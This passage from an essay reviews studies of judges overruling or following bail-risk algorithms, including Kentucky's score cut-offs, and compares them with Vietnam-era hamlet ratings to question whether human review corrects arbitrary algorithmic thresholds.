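Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions, on average, than a bail algorithm when they overruled it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge could not look better just by jailing more people. Overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

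When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues and overruled it about as often, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

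Judges outperformed the tool in one place and mostly did worse than it in the other. The tools, courts and methods differed, so there is no reason to expect the same result. In both places, judges often overruled the machine without being reliably right to do so. A rule that lets a human overrule a machine is therefore not enough to show that errors get caught. An army would also need to know how often its officers are right when they reject the machine's advice.

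### One point either side of a line

The closest parallel to the HES cut-offs comes from Kentucky. From March 2011, according to the Minneapolis Fed, the state's bail algorithm classed defendants with 0 to 5 points as low risk, those with 6 to 13 as moderate risk, and those with 14 or more as high risk. Judges already had these predictions when a new policy began in June 2011. It recommended that they not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, meaning those with 13 points or fewer.

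Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Some other things also changed at the line between moderate and high risk, so a simple comparison of 13 and 14 would mislead. But they changed there both before and after June 2011. Subtracting the earlier jump from the later one removes them:

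Effect of the recommendation = jump at the line after June 2011 − jump at the line before

The new policy complicated the analysis because it also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored until then. Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common for defendants near the line where the recommendation changed.

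Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors, although the risk level could hardly have given judges any new information. Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, whoever designed the system shares the blame. An officer who bombs a hamlet with a bad grade, or spares one with a good grade, might feel similarly protected, though nobody has tested this on targeting staff.

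Mistaken recommendations can have the same influence. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of errors in calculating the sentences that official guidelines recommended. Errors that made a recommendation too high or too low still affected the sentence, so judges did not fully correct them.

### Whether a reviewer corrects an arbitrary cut-off

If reviewers fully corrected for an arbitrary cut-off, they would treat cases just above and just below it alike. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed judges' decisions at the cut-off, and in the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell sharply where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detain. These officials were trained, free to disagree, and able to read about each defendant. The experiments therefore give little support to the view that human review removes the effect of a cut-off. Their results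 are consistent with the jumps in Vietnam, where planners often knew much less about a hamlet than a judge knows about a defendant.

Showing reviewers how close a case is to the line between two ratings might help. For instance, a display could show that one fewer attack would have made a hamlet a B. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) noted a significant lack of studies on how people respond to such explanations. The West Point results are somewhat encouraging because cadets paid attention to a statement about reliability, but they also followed it when it was meaningless.

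The best evidence for human review comes from the 10 percent of judges who improved on the algorithm by using relevant facts it lacked. A planner in Vietnam who had no fresh intelligence about a hamlet could not have improved on its grade, however carefully he read it.
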